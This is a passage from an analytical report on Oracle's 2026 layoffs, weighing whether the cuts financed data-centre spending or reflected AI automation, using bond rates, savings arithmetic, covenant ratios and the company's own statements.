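The notes had a face value of $43.0 billion, and Oracle received $42.7 billion after costs. The notes and the preferred stock together brought in more than Oracle needed that year, and it ended May 2026 with $31.9 billion in cash and securities. Without them, it would have used up all the cash it started with and still been about $16 billion short. In March 2026, FOX 4's *Oracle expected to slash thousands of jobs*, citing Bloomberg, described a "cash crunch". The term is accurate in that Oracle depended on outside money, but the company was not about to run out.

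This approach has left Oracle with large and growing obligations. Its borrowings rose by 40% in the year, from $92.9 billion to $130.1 billion. It had also signed $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and with terms of 15 to 19 years. Accounting rules keep such leases off the balance sheet until they start, so they are not part of the $130.1 billion. Spread evenly over their terms, the leases would cost roughly $14 billion to $17 billion a year.

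Oracle has kept raising money since, selling $20 billion of new shares between June and August 2026 at an average of about $141 each. On 2 November it began selling another $10 billion of bonds, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026), days after publishing a new capital expenditure plan. Oracle had said in its June results that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, so its need for cash had evidently grown faster than it had forecast.

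### Pressure from investors before the layoffs

Rating agencies were worried well before March 2026. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. On S&P's scale, BBB- is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and anything below it is speculative, or "junk". Some funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds, so a company that falls below BBB- loses some of its lenders and usually has to pay the others higher interest.

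In 2025 S&P and Moody's both changed their outlook on Oracle to negative, a warning that a lower rating might follow. Moody's put Oracle's debt at more than four times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), according to *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion*. Moody's also put free cash flow for fiscal 2025 at minus $5.1 billion, compared with Oracle's own figure of minus $0.4 billion. The difference matches the $4.7 billion Oracle paid in dividends, which Moody's apparently subtracted. S&P expected capital expenditure of nearly $27 billion in fiscal 2026, and Oracle spent twice as much.

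By January 2026 the concern had spread to investors. Slashdot's *Oracle May Slash Up To 30,000 Jobs*, which quotes The Register, reports that TD Cowen found both shareholders and lenders questioning how Oracle would finance its data centres. The bank estimated that the OpenAI contract alone would require $156 billion of capital spending. That month, HIT Consultant (2026) reported that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had tripled in recent months. Investors buy this insurance through credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The rise shows growing concern, but if the price was very low to begin with, it doesn't mean that investors expected a default.

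In early February, Oracle's shares were about 50% below their September 2025 peak, according to Stocktwits' *Oracle Analyst Warns Of 30,000 Layoffs, Asset Sale*. On 9 March, Fortune (2026) reported that they had fallen about 20% since the start of the year, and linked the fall partly to Oracle's borrowing and negative free cash flow. In January, bondholders who had bought notes in September 2025 sued Oracle, alleging that it had failed to disclose how much more it would soon need to borrow.

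The interest rates on Oracle's own bonds are better evidence because they show what lenders actually charged. Oracle sold two large sets of bonds in fiscal 2026, five months apart.

| Approximate term | Rate, September 2025 | Rate, February 2026 | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.45% | 4.95% | 0.50 |
| 10 years | 5.20% | 5.70% | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 5.875% | 6.55% | 0.675 |
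| 30 years | 5.95% | 6.70% | 0.75 |
| 40 years | 6.10% | 6.85% | 0.75 |

Changes in general interest rates may explain part of the increase. But rates rose most on the longest loans, as one would expect if lenders had become less sure about Oracle's distant future.

Oracle could still raise money, however. Within days of announcing its fundraising plan in February, it had raised $30 billion from bonds and preferred stock, and it described the order book as a record. On 6 March, 25 days before the layoffs, a group of banks replaced its $6 billion credit line with one of $10 billion. The reports that US banks were pulling back concerned loans for data centre projects linked to Oracle, not loans to Oracle. This still mattered to the company, because a developer that can't borrow can't finish a building Oracle has agreed to lease. But at the end of March, Oracle's own problem was the cost of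 raising money. No bank or investor is publicly known to have asked for job cuts in return for funding.

### The downgrade in July and its consequences

S&P lowered Oracle's long-term rating from BBB to BBB- on 9 July 2026, more than three months after the layoffs. According to PPC Land, it also cut Oracle's short-term debt rating but set the outlook at stable, which suggests it was not planning another cut soon. Oracle's prospectus for the November bonds, as reported by 金融界, confirms the new rating, listing expected ratings of BBB- from S&P, Baa2 from Moody's and BBB from Fitch. Moody's and Fitch's ratings are equivalent, and one notch above S&P's.

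S&P downgraded Oracle because of rising capital expenditure, an uncertain path to profit, fast-changing competition and dependence on a few customers, according to Vandit P, writing for the bond-trading platform BondbloX. The downgrade had little to do with payroll. Oracle had told investors to expect capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, while S&P had been assuming $60 billion. The difference of $30 billion or more is at least ten times any realistic estimate of the annual savings from the job cuts.

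Koharki (2026) argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that S&P's own figures pointed to a lower rating. Oracle's ten-year bonds already had yields closer to those of junk bonds, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. TradingKey's *Oracle Shares Fall 4% to One-Year Low* reported that the shares fell on 20 July to their lowest price since April 2025. An analysis carried by Euronext in August attributed investors' alarm to the June annual results, which showed how much Oracle was spending and how many leases it had signed.

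A dispute in Wisconsin shows how a weak credit rating can cost money directly. Under the state's rules for large electricity users, a data centre operator with an S&P rating below A- must provide collateral for the electrical equipment the utility builds for it. The Jerusalem Post's *AI bet goes awry* puts the collateral for Oracle's planned site in Port Washington at more than $7 billion, and the cost of maintaining that guarantee at over $100 million a year. Oracle sued the state regulator weeks before the downgrade, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. Its old rating of BBB was already too low, and since the July downgrade it would have to rise three notches to avoid the requirement.

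### TD Cowen's estimate of the savings

The claim that the layoffs would release a lot of money rests on one number. TD Cowen estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would free $8 billion to $10 billion of cash flow. HIT Consultant describes this as an annual saving. Dividing it by the number of jobs shows what each employee would have had to cost Oracle per year:

| Jobs cut | If the cuts save $8 billion | If the cuts save $10 billion |
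|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| 30,000 | $267,000 | $333,000 |

Press reports, such as eWeek's *Oracle Axes Up to 12,000 Jobs in India, Its Biggest Hub* (2026), usually pair the savings with the highest figure for jobs cut. This gives the lowest cost per person, $267,000, but even that is too high for an average Oracle employee.

According to its accounts, Oracle's total operating costs in fiscal 2026 were about $46.8 billion (revenue minus operating income). About $13.9 billion of that went on depreciation, amortisation, operating leases, restructuring and other minor items. Even if the rest had all gone on staff, the average cost would have been about $217,000 per employee. The true average must be well below that, because the rest also covers electricity, contractors, advertising and many other expenses. For the layoffs to have paid for the data centres, the people dismissed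 would have had to cost much more than their colleagues, although many of them worked in lower-wage countries.

The estimate would make more sense if it covered several years. Over three years, savings of $8 billion to $10 billion from cutting 30,000 jobs come to $89,000 to $111,000 per job per year, close to typical pay at Oracle. The Next Web and eWeek give no time period for the savings, so TD Cowen may have meant a total over several years, and some readers may have taken it for an annual figure.

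If the cuts saved $8 billion to $10 billion a year for five years, they would cover between a quarter and a third of the $156 billion that TD Cowen estimated the OpenAI contract required. A one-time saving of that size would cover about 6%.

### A better estimate

A more realistic estimate uses the median Oracle employee's pay, which SmarterArticles puts at $94,740. At that rate, 21,000 employees cost about $2 billion a year, or 3.6% of capital expenditure in fiscal 2026. Oracle's proxy statement (Oracle, 2025) gives an older figure of $98,899 for fiscal 2025, which would bring the total to $2.1 billion.

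The median is a convenient starting point but probably too low. Relatively few highly paid people can raise the average without changing the median, and the figure leaves out some employment costs, such as payroll taxes. Oracle's workforce also shrank proportionally more in the United States, where pay is higher.

An alternative is to assume that each US job costs Oracle $200,000 a year, including benefits and taxes, and each job elsewhere costs $70,000. The net fall of 9,000 jobs in the United States and 12,000 abroad would then save $2.6 billion a year, or about $126,000 per job. The next table compares this with a lower and a higher assumption, and shows the savings if Oracle had cut 30,000 jobs and replaced none of them.

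| Annual cost per job | Savings from 21,000 jobs | Share of capital expenditure | Savings from 30,000 jobs | Share of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $94,740 (median pay) | $2.0 billion | 3.6% | $2.8 billion | 5.1% |
| $126,000 (assumed mix) | $2.6 billion | 4.7% | $3.8 billion | 6.8% |
| $200,000 (every job at US cost) | $4.2 billion | 7.5% | $6.0 billion | 10.8% |

The columns for 21,000 jobs give a better estimate of the savings, because Oracle also has to pay the people it hired during the year. Even in the least plausible case in the table, 30,000 jobs at $200,000 each, Oracle would save only $6 billion.

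Counting stock-based pay in full as a saving would overstate the cash that the cuts freed, because Oracle pays it in new shares. Oracle recorded $4.8 billion of this pay in fiscal 2026, or about $32,000 per employee, which reduced its reported profit. When a dismissed employee forfeits unvested shares, Oracle issues fewer new ones. This benefits other shareholders but gives Oracle no money to spend on servers.

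Oracle's later results can be used to check these assumptions. According to SmarterArticles, Oracle spent about $342 million less on sales and marketing, research and development, and administration between June and August 2026 than a year earlier, or about $1.4 billion less over a full year. These functions accounted for 14,000 of the 21,000 net job losses in fiscal 2026, so the saving is about $98,000 a year per job. At that rate, all 21,000 job losses would save about $2.1 billion a year.

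This check is rough because those budgets include costs other than staff, the people who stayed may have had pay rises, and the number of employees changed between May and August. But an annual saving of $8 billion should have had a much larger effect on the budgets.

### Severance and the timing of the savings

The layoffs had upfront costs. Oracle paid $1.3 billion in cash for restructuring in fiscal 2026 and another $324 million under the 2026 Restructuring Plan in the following quarter. Oracle would need about eight months to recover the $1.8 billion it booked for the plan in fiscal 2026 if the net saving is $2.6 billion a year, or about eleven months if it is $2 billion.

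The dismissals of 31 March came too late to help pay for construction in fiscal 2026, which ended two months later. Some staff in the United States remained on the payroll until 1 June. Even if all 21,000 jobs had ended on 31 March, Oracle would have saved about $0.4 billion by the end of the fiscal year. It booked about twice that in restructuring charges over the same period, though it had not yet paid the full amount. The cuts could not contribute meaningfully to the cost of data centres until fiscal 2027 or later.

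Oracle's planned spending was also higher by then, at $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027. A full year of savings, at $2.6 billion, would cover less than 3% of that, or about ten days of construction and equipment.

### Could smaller savings still have reassured lenders?

The best argument for the financing explanation is compatible with all this arithmetic. Cutting wages can help a company borrow for a data centre even if the savings do not pay for it directly. The savings recur every year and raise the profits from which Oracle pays interest, and lenders may take layoffs as a sign that management is willing to control costs.

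The savings from the job cuts could roughly cover the interest on a year's worth of new bonds, which gives this argument some support. At the rates in Oracle's annual report, the $43 billion of notes it issued in fiscal 2026 cost about $2.4 billion a year in interest, about as much as the cuts save. The savings could not replace the borrowed money itself.

Other recurring costs are much larger than the estimated savings from the layoffs. Oracle's total interest expense was $4.6 billion in fiscal 2026. In the quarter to August 2026 it was $1.4 billion, or $5.7 billion at an annual rate. Leases that have yet to begin will add many billions more. Dividends cost $5.8 billion, more than twice the estimated savings. If Oracle had only wanted cash for construction, it could have cut its dividend instead of jobs. That would have upset shareholders, so keeping the dividend is consistent with a wish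 to reassure them.

Oracle had already saved cash by buying back fewer of its own shares. It spent $3.2 billion on them in fiscal 2024, including shares it withheld to pay employees' taxes, and $0.2 billion in fiscal 2026. This freed about $3 billion a year, slightly more than the estimated savings from cutting 21,000 jobs.

#### The loan covenant

If lenders had forced Oracle to cut costs, the most likely instrument would have been a covenant, a condition that a borrower must meet to keep a loan. The $10 billion credit line from March 2026 has one. At the end of every quarter, Oracle's EBITDA must be at least three times its net interest expense:

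EBITDA ÷ net interest expense ≥ 3.0

The credit agreement defines both terms in its own way, but the ratio can be estimated from the published accounts. Operating income of $20.6 billion plus $9.3 billion of depreciation and amortisation gives EBITDA of $29.9 billion. Interest expense of $4.6 billion less $0.8 billion of interest income gives net interest of $3.8 billion. The ratio is therefore about 7.8, well above the minimum. Without subtracting interest income, it would still be 6.5.

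Adding $2.6 billion of savings to earnings would raise the ratio from 7.8 to about 8.5, but Oracle did not need the increase to meet the covenant. With earnings unchanged, its net interest would have to reach about $10 billion a year to break the covenant, which would take around $110 billion of extra debt at the average rate on its recent notes. Oracle reported that it was complying with all its debt covenants on 31 May 2026, and it had borrowed nothing under this credit line.

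#### Debt compared with earnings

Rating agencies closely watch the ratio of debt to EBITDA, and the cuts help more on this measure. Euronext put Oracle's ratio at about 4.3, based on the company's reported numbers. An extra $2.6 billion of earnings would lower it to 4.0. With those earnings, Oracle could instead borrow another $11 billion and keep the ratio at 4.3.

That is a meaningful amount, but Oracle needed far more. It began selling nearly as much in new bonds in November alone. The agencies also count obligations, such as leases, that the simple ratio omits. The savings gave Oracle a little more room to borrow, which it was likely to use up quickly.

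#### How lenders responded

There is little sign that the layoffs reassured lenders. S&P still lowered Oracle's credit rating, for reasons that a smaller payroll could not address. In November, Oracle's longest new bonds, which run for 20 years, were initially marketed at a yield about 3.6 percentage points above that of US government debt, according to 金融界. Sellers often lower the initial yield if demand is strong, so the final yield may have been lower.

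Oracle may still have been trying to reassure lenders. It may have failed, or its borrowing costs might have risen even more without the cuts. But the claim that the cuts made the data centres affordable requires evidence that lenders offered better terms because of the layoffs, and none has become public.

#### Profits

The savings look much more important next to Oracle's profits. Oracle's non-GAAP operating income, which leaves out stock-based pay, restructuring charges and some other costs that standard accounting rules include, rose by about $4 billion in fiscal 2026, to $28.9 billion. Savings of $2.6 billion a year equal about two thirds of that increase. Because the measure excludes restructuring charges, it includes the savings from a layoff but not the cost of severance.

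It also leaves out interest and most of the upfront cost of building a data centre. Job cuts can therefore greatly improve this measure while barely changing a company's free cash flow. The cuts could matter to investors who judge Oracle mainly by its profit margins, even though the savings cover only a few per cent of its capital expenditure.

### What Oracle has said about its reasons

Oracle has not said that it dismissed people to pay for data centres. In the dismissal emails, it referred only to business needs and organisational change. Its published funding plans did not rely on savings from job cuts. In February and March 2026, it described a plan to raise up to $50 billion from debt and equity, and said that under its newest contracts customers would pay for much of the equipment.

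Oracle came closest to admitting that the cuts paid for data centres when it wrote in its annual report that it had partly offset the savings from the 2026 Restructuring Plan with investments in its cloud business, including its "second-generation cloud infrastructure". It also said that most of the plan's initiatives supported its emphasis on cloud products. This links the job cuts to cloud spending only loosely, because the passage refers to investment in "resources and geographies", which could mean engineers and offices as well as data centres. Oracle has used the term "second-generation" for its cloud since about 2018, so the wording may be older than the AI contracts.

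Oracle's other statements stress efficiency and profit. Oracle (2026) spoke of financial discipline and of allocating capital efficiently when it announced Hilary Maxson's appointment as chief financial officer, less than a week after the layoffs. In June it attributed record operating income partly to "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter", the quarter in which it sent the dismissal emails. In September Maxson told analysts that such actions were helping to protect margins.

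Executives may also have had a personal incentive to raise non-GAAP operating income. According to the 2025 proxy statement, growth in this figure determined the annual bonuses of several top executives and the size of the bonus pool for eligible employees. Job cuts raise the figure, and severance does not reduce it. The incentive was weaker because Oracle's board committee decided not to pay these bonuses for fiscal 2025. The bonus rules also predate the two chief executives in charge in March 2026, whose terms may differ.

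Outside analysts disagreed about the motive from the start. Constellation Research, a technology research firm, wrote that Oracle was "clearly choosing GPUs over people", but also considered that it might simply be trimming its workforce after buying Cerner. The 539 layoffs in Kansas City, where Cerner was based, fit the second explanation better than the cuts in sales, NetSuite and cloud infrastructure do.

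The order of events also complicates the financing explanation. Oracle approved the restructuring plan in the summer of 2025, when its free cash flow had only just turned negative and before it sold the first of the year's $43 billion of notes. It increased the plan's budget to $2.1 billion in March 2026, a month after raising $30 billion and five days after securing the larger credit line. Lenders had therefore provided that money before Oracle announced the increase, although some may have expected more cuts because TD Cowen's forecast was already public. But Oracle knew it would need to raise more, so it still had a reason to show future investors that it could control its costs.

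## Whether AI took over the work

Oracle says AI has helped it develop software with fewer people. Its workforce fell by a net 21,000 employees, but no public evidence shows that AI took over most of their work. Oracle has made a specific claim about AI only for its software developers. Research and development accounts for a third of the net fall, and sales and marketing lost a larger share of its staff than research and development did.

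The automation explanation is that Oracle cut jobs because AI tools now do the work or let fewer people do it. Oracle's own statements support this explanation but not the financing one. How strongly they support it depends on what "because of AI" means.

### Four meanings of "laid off because of AI"

People use the phrase for at least four different situations. All the companies here are invented.

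- Replacement: AI already does the task. A company employs 20 people to sort support requests and send each one to the right team. An AI system takes over the sorting in January, and the company dismisses the 20 people in March.
- Higher productivity: AI lets fewer people do the task. Ten programmers used to finish 100 features a year. With AI tools, seven can finish 100, and the company dismisses three.
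- Anticipation: the employer expects AI to do the task later and cuts ahead. A bank thinks AI will draft its customer letters within a year. It dismisses half of its 30 letter writers now, before testing any system.
- Pretext: the employer names AI for cuts it made on other grounds. A software firm loses its largest customer and dismisses 40 salespeople to save money. It tells investors that AI has made selling more efficient.

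Different evidence supports each one:

| Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The system did the job before the layoff, and nobody picks up the work afterwards | Colleagues, contractors or new hires take over the work |
| Higher productivity | The remaining staff produce as much as the whole team did | Output falls, or the remaining staff work longer hours |
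| Anticipation | Internal plans count on savings from tools that are not yet in use | The tools were in full use when the company made the cuts |
| Pretext | Managers set a savings target before anyone mentioned AI, or cut jobs that no AI tool had changed | Records from before the decision show what AI did in those jobs |

Most of this evidence is inside the company, and one layoff can fit several of the descriptions. Higher productivity doesn't force a company to cut jobs. The ten programmers could all stay and finish 143 features. The company dismisses three of them only if it has no use for the extra 43, or if it wants the money more than the features. So AI and a need for cash can both cause the same job loss.

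JP Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, accepts only the strictest definition of AI replacing workers. Gownder told Computer Weekly that this happens when an organisation has a "vetted, proven and deployed" system that does employees' work the day after they leave. Layoffs that meet this definition are rare, because even big technology firms lack AI agents mature enough to do dozens of different kinds of job. The three dismissed programmers would not count as replaced by AI under this definition, though they too would have kept their jobs without it.

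### What Oracle has said about AI and jobs

Oracle did not mention AI when it warned investors about workforce restructurings in its annual report for fiscal 2025. It listed management changes, product changes, performance issues, changes in strategy and acquisitions as reasons for adjusting its workforce.

The first report of a link between the layoffs and AI doing the work came in early March 2026, when Bloomberg's *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* (Ford, 2026) reported that the planned cuts would target roles expected to shrink because of AI. If so, Oracle would be cutting those jobs in anticipation of AI taking over the work. The article also described the cuts as part of an effort to manage cash flow and reported a hiring freeze in the cloud unit.

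Days later, in its results release of 10 March, Oracle itself wrote that AI code generation was letting it "build more software in less time with fewer people". It said it was building more applications, for more industries, at a lower cost. It also described smaller product development teams and wrote that it had "been restructuring" them, so some of the change must have come before March.

The release gave no figures on the number of developers, their output or the savings. Smaller teams don't always mean fewer staff, since a division that splits ten teams of ten into twenty teams of five still employs 100 people. "Fewer people" is a stronger claim, but it could mean fewer people per product rather than fewer overall.

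Oracle also had a reason unrelated to layoffs to talk up its use of AI. Investors feared that AI coding tools would let customers write their own software instead of subscribing to it. On that day's earnings call, co-chief executive Mike Sicilia said the tools would be a threat "if we weren't adopting them", as Fisher reports. Larry Ellison called the feared collapse the "SaaSpocalypse" and said it applied to others.

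Three weeks later, Oracle did not mention AI in the dismissal emails. It returned to the subject in June, in its annual report for fiscal 2026. The risk factor on restructurings has the same heading and list of reasons as the year before, but Oracle added that the adoption and deployment of AI across its operations "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

Oracle also changed how it described restructuring in its risk factors. In 2025 it warned of "temporarily reduced productivity while employees adjust", but in 2026 it warned only of "reduced productivity". It added that AI tools may require new skills and that it might fail to retrain current employees. Dropping "temporarily" suggests that Oracle was not confident AI had already made up for the missing staff, although the change may have been only a lawyer's edit.

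In the accounting note on the 2026 Restructuring Plan, Oracle named AI as one way to improve efficiency "across certain functions", but did not name the functions. The new sentence on AI is less clearly connected to the plan. It begins with "In addition" and follows the reasons for adjustments under the existing restructuring plan, so taken alone it could refer to other reductions, such as jobs that Oracle left empty when people resigned.

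Oracle gave the BBC a different account that month. According to TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI*, the company said it would "restructure our development group" as its cloud and AI businesses grew, so that it had the right people for those products. In this account, AI is something Oracle sells, and a company that dismisses a specialist in older software and hires an engineer for AI data centres has changed its business without automating anyone's job. In its September results release, Oracle wrote at length about AI products for customers but did not mention AI's effect on its own staffing.

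### What a risk factor commits a company to

US rules require listed companies to describe the main risks of investing in them. These warnings help protect a company from lawsuits, but a false statement in an annual report can lead to a lawsuit or regulatory action. US law gives forecasts some protection that statements about the past do not get, so "have resulted" commits Oracle to more than "may continue to result".

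Oracle's statement that adopting AI had resulted in reductions gives no number, date, country or type of job. It would be true whether AI had led to 50 job losses or 15,000. It also doesn't specify whether AI replaced workers, made them more productive, or was only expected to do so, because a company that cuts jobs ahead of an AI project could make the same statement.

Companies also have a legal reason to use the past tense. US courts have sometimes found a warning misleading because it described something that had already happened as only a possibility. A careful lawyer might therefore insist on "have resulted" after only a few AI-related job losses.

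Some coverage went much further than Oracle had. The Next Web (2026) called the sentence the most candid admission yet that AI was "replacing jobs at scale", though Oracle had mentioned neither replacement nor scale. Neowin went further still with the headline *AI is indeed eliminating jobs and Oracle just proved it*. The sentence is good evidence that some people at Oracle lost their jobs because of AI, but it doesn't show how many.

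### The emphasis on cloud products

Elsewhere in the annual report, in its discussion of the year's results, Oracle gave a reason for the plan that doesn't involve AI. It wrote that most of the plan's initiatives served its "continued emphasis" on developing, marketing, selling and delivering cloud products. This seems to count against the automation explanation, because Oracle presents the cuts as part of a change in what it sells.

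But Oracle used almost the same passage to describe its 2024 plan in its annual report for fiscal 2025. The main difference is the plan's name. Oracle may have kept the text because it was still true or because nobody revised it. Oracle added the sentence on AI in 2026, so that sentence is better evidence of what had changed.

The two explanations are also compatible. Oracle could move staff and money towards its cloud business while using AI to develop cloud software with smaller teams.

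### Staff and spending compared

If AI let Oracle do the same work with fewer people, spending on staff should have fallen. At first sight, the accounts for fiscal 2026 don't match this expectation. Research and development lost 14% of its staff, but its expenses rose 4%, from $9.9 billion to $10.3 billion. Sales and marketing lost 19% of its staff, but its expenses fell only 4%.

Much of this is due to timing, because Oracle counts its staff on one day, 31 May, while its expenses cover the whole year. If research and development had 50,000 people for ten months and 43,000 for the last two, the average for the year would be about 48,800, only 2% below the starting number. A modest pay rise would then be enough to raise total expenses.

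As a check, the next table shows quarterly results from the June release (Oracle, 2026) and the September release. Each expense figure is the change from the same months a year earlier.

| Function | Staff, year to 31 May 2026 | Expenses, June 2025–February 2026 | Expenses, March–May 2026 | Expenses, June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | −14% | +6% | −2% | −4% |
| Sales and marketing | −19% | −1% | −10% | −12% |
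| Services | −8% | −1% | +1% | −4% |
| General and administrative | −8% | +3% | −5% | 0% |

*The figures for June to February are full-year expenses minus those for March to May.*

Research and sales expenses fell after the March layoffs took effect, which is consistent with many of the cuts coming late in the year. Severance does not affect the comparison because Oracle records it separately.

#### Research and development

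Timing can't explain everything. Research and development started the June to August 2026 quarter with 14% fewer people than a year earlier, but its expenses were still only 4% lower, or 6% lower without stock-based pay. Dividing the quarter's expenses by the staff at its start, and multiplying by four, gives an annual cost per person of about $223,000, up 12% from about $199,000 a year earlier.

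There are several possible reasons. Oracle may have mostly dismissed lower-paid people, including engineers in India, or given raises to those it wanted to keep. It may also be spending more on AI tools and computing power for its developers. In fiscal 2026 its spending on computer equipment for research and development rose by $132 million, though the extra money could equally have gone toward testing new products.

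That last possibility fits the automation explanation best, because a company that replaces labour with AI has to pay for the AI. But $132 million is only 1.3% of the research budget. Employee costs also rose by $234 million over the year, including about $167 million in stock-based pay.

#### Sales and marketing

Automation explains the cuts in sales less well. The net fall of 6,000 sales staff was almost as large as the fall in research and development, but Oracle has never published a claim that AI was doing its salespeople's work. A simpler explanation is the change in what Oracle sells. Software licence revenue fell 9% in fiscal 2026, while much of the growth came from very large contracts with a few AI developers. Such contracts need far fewer salespeople per dollar than licences sold to thousands of companies.

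Forrester's *What Oracle’s Layoffs Really Signal For B2B Marketing, Sales, And Revenue Operations* similarly argues that companies are cutting roles that no longer fit because "the economics changed", not because AI suddenly made people unnecessary. This is an outside analyst's interpretation, but it fits the sales figures.

#### Services and contractors

In Oracle's services business, employee costs fell by $54 million in fiscal 2026, while spending on outside contractors rose by $37 million. Contractors, rather than AI, may have taken over the work of dismissed employees.

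The $37 million increase is too small to show that this happened on a large scale. If each contractor cost $100,000 a year, it would pay for 370 of them, while the services staff shrank by about 3,000. Oracle had also cut its contractor spending by $158 million the year before, so the increase reversed less than a quarter of that cut. Services revenue grew 10%, and companies commonly hire contractors to handle extra work.

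The same growth could reflect higher productivity. Services revenue per employee, based on year-end headcount, rose 19%, from about $141,000 to $169,000. That overstates the improvement, because people who left in the spring had helped earn most of the year's revenue. Higher prices or busier consultants could have had the same effect as AI.

Work can also leave a company without appearing in its contractor budget, when customers pay other firms to do it. The consultant Rhos Dyke, for example, told Millward that the September layoffs could bring more business to Oracle's partners.

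### The 47 database administrators in Austin

The most specific story of AI replacing Oracle staff concerns a team of 47 database administrators in Austin, the people who keep databases running, back them up and fix faults. investingLive's *Oracle layoffs could reach 45000* (2026) reported on 12 March that automated tools, supervised by three senior architects, had largely taken over the team's work. If true, this would be a clear example of replacement.

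The article attributes the story to an unnamed source and cites no document, named employee or earlier report. It also says that Oracle had tested AI agents on database administration for about eight months, and that some planning for customers' systems had dropped from six weeks to six hours.

The article also describes 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts as publicly confirmed by Oracle, but that range was only TD Cowen's forecast. It reports severance of up to 18 months' salary with early vesting of shares, whereas the US terms reported after 31 March were capped at 26 weeks' base pay, with no early vesting. A few employees may have had better terms, but the article is not a reliable source on what Oracle was doing.

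According to the article, internal data showed that the AI could handle about 94% of database issues, which matches the 94% reduction from 47 people to three. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have calculated one number from the other. The figures support each other less than they seem to, because the match would make sense only if every issue took the same amount of time, and the 6% left for people are probably the hardest. The article is also unclear about whether the AI addressed the issues or only detected them. Its summary says the tools could detect them, while the main text says they could "detect and address" them.

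The basic idea is still plausible. Before the layoffs, Oracle was selling Autonomous Database, which it described in its fiscal 2025 annual report as automating routine administration such as maintenance, tuning, patching and backup. It advertised lower labour costs as a benefit. These are largely the tasks that investingLive says the AI agents took over. Oracle could well have used its own technology to shrink such a team, but some of that automation is older than the AI agents in the story.

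Public records can't confirm or refute the account, because a layoff of 44 people in Texas would not by itself have required a WARN notice. Even if every detail is correct, the 44 jobs are about 0.2% of the net fall of 21,000.

### How much more Oracle's developers would need to produce

Oracle's research and development staff has shrunk by 14%, so its claim about developers requires each remaining person to produce 16% more to keep output the same. AI would not have to do most of a developer's work to achieve that.

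Faster coding doesn't raise output by the same amount, however, because people still have to decide what to build, check it and get it to customers. If AI halves coding time, developers who spend 40% of their time on coding save 20% of their total time and can produce 25% more. Those who spend only 20% on coding save 10% and can produce 11% more, which would not be enough.

This arithmetic shows only that Oracle's claim is possible. Oracle's programs are old, large and critical to its customers, so changing them may need a lot of checking. Research and development also includes people who do little programming, such as product managers.

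Even a large enough gain would not explain why Oracle cut its teams instead of keeping everyone and building more software. One possible reason is that it needed cash.

### Counting layoffs attributed to AI

The tracking website Layoffs.fyi had counted about 119,800 layoffs at 196 technology companies by June 2026. Neowin cites this count as evidence that AI is eliminating jobs, but the count includes layoffs for every reason, so it doesn't show how many people lost their jobs because of AI.

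Counts of layoffs attributed to AI usually rely on the reasons employers give, so they can't separate pretexts from real effects, and they miss employers that use AI to cut jobs but don't mention it. At Oracle, a count based on the dismissal emails would attribute none of the layoffs to AI, while one based on headlines about the annual report could attribute the whole net fall of 21,000 employees to it.

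### Is AI a pretext?

Critics accuse employers of blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. According to Neowin, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story linking AI to job losses "too lazy" and asked how people could already be losing jobs when AI had only just arrived. Huang has a financial interest in the question, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and would suffer from a public backlash against AI.

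The case against Oracle rests mainly on incentives and timing. Investors would rather hear that a company has become more efficient than that it is short of cash. Oracle also sells AI software to businesses, so every claim about its own savings helps advertise its products. Gownder thinks the cuts had more to do with raising the share price than with AI. Oracle had booked more than half of the restructuring plan's original budget before it first mentioned AI in connection with the plan.

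There are also good arguments that Oracle wasn't using AI as an excuse. It left AI out of the emails to the people it dismissed, and gave the subject only one sentence in a long list of risks. Claiming that AI has replaced workers can also damage morale, provoke unions and politicians, and expose the company to lawsuits if the claim is false. Oracle didn't need to take those risks, because its usual wording about efficiency and strategy would have been enough.

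The late mention of AI does not settle the question either, because coding tools were improving quickly. A company could have started a restructuring for ordinary reasons in the summer of 2025 and found by early 2026 that these tools allowed it to cut its development teams further. AI would then explain part of the later cuts but few of the earlier ones.

The charge that Oracle used AI as a pretext for layoffs is weakest for software developers, because Oracle's specific claim about them needs only a moderate gain in productivity to be true. The charge is stronger when someone uses that claim to explain the whole net fall of 21,000 in headcount, two thirds of which was outside research and development. Oracle has never attributed the whole fall to AI. It said that AI had led to some reductions but did not say how many.
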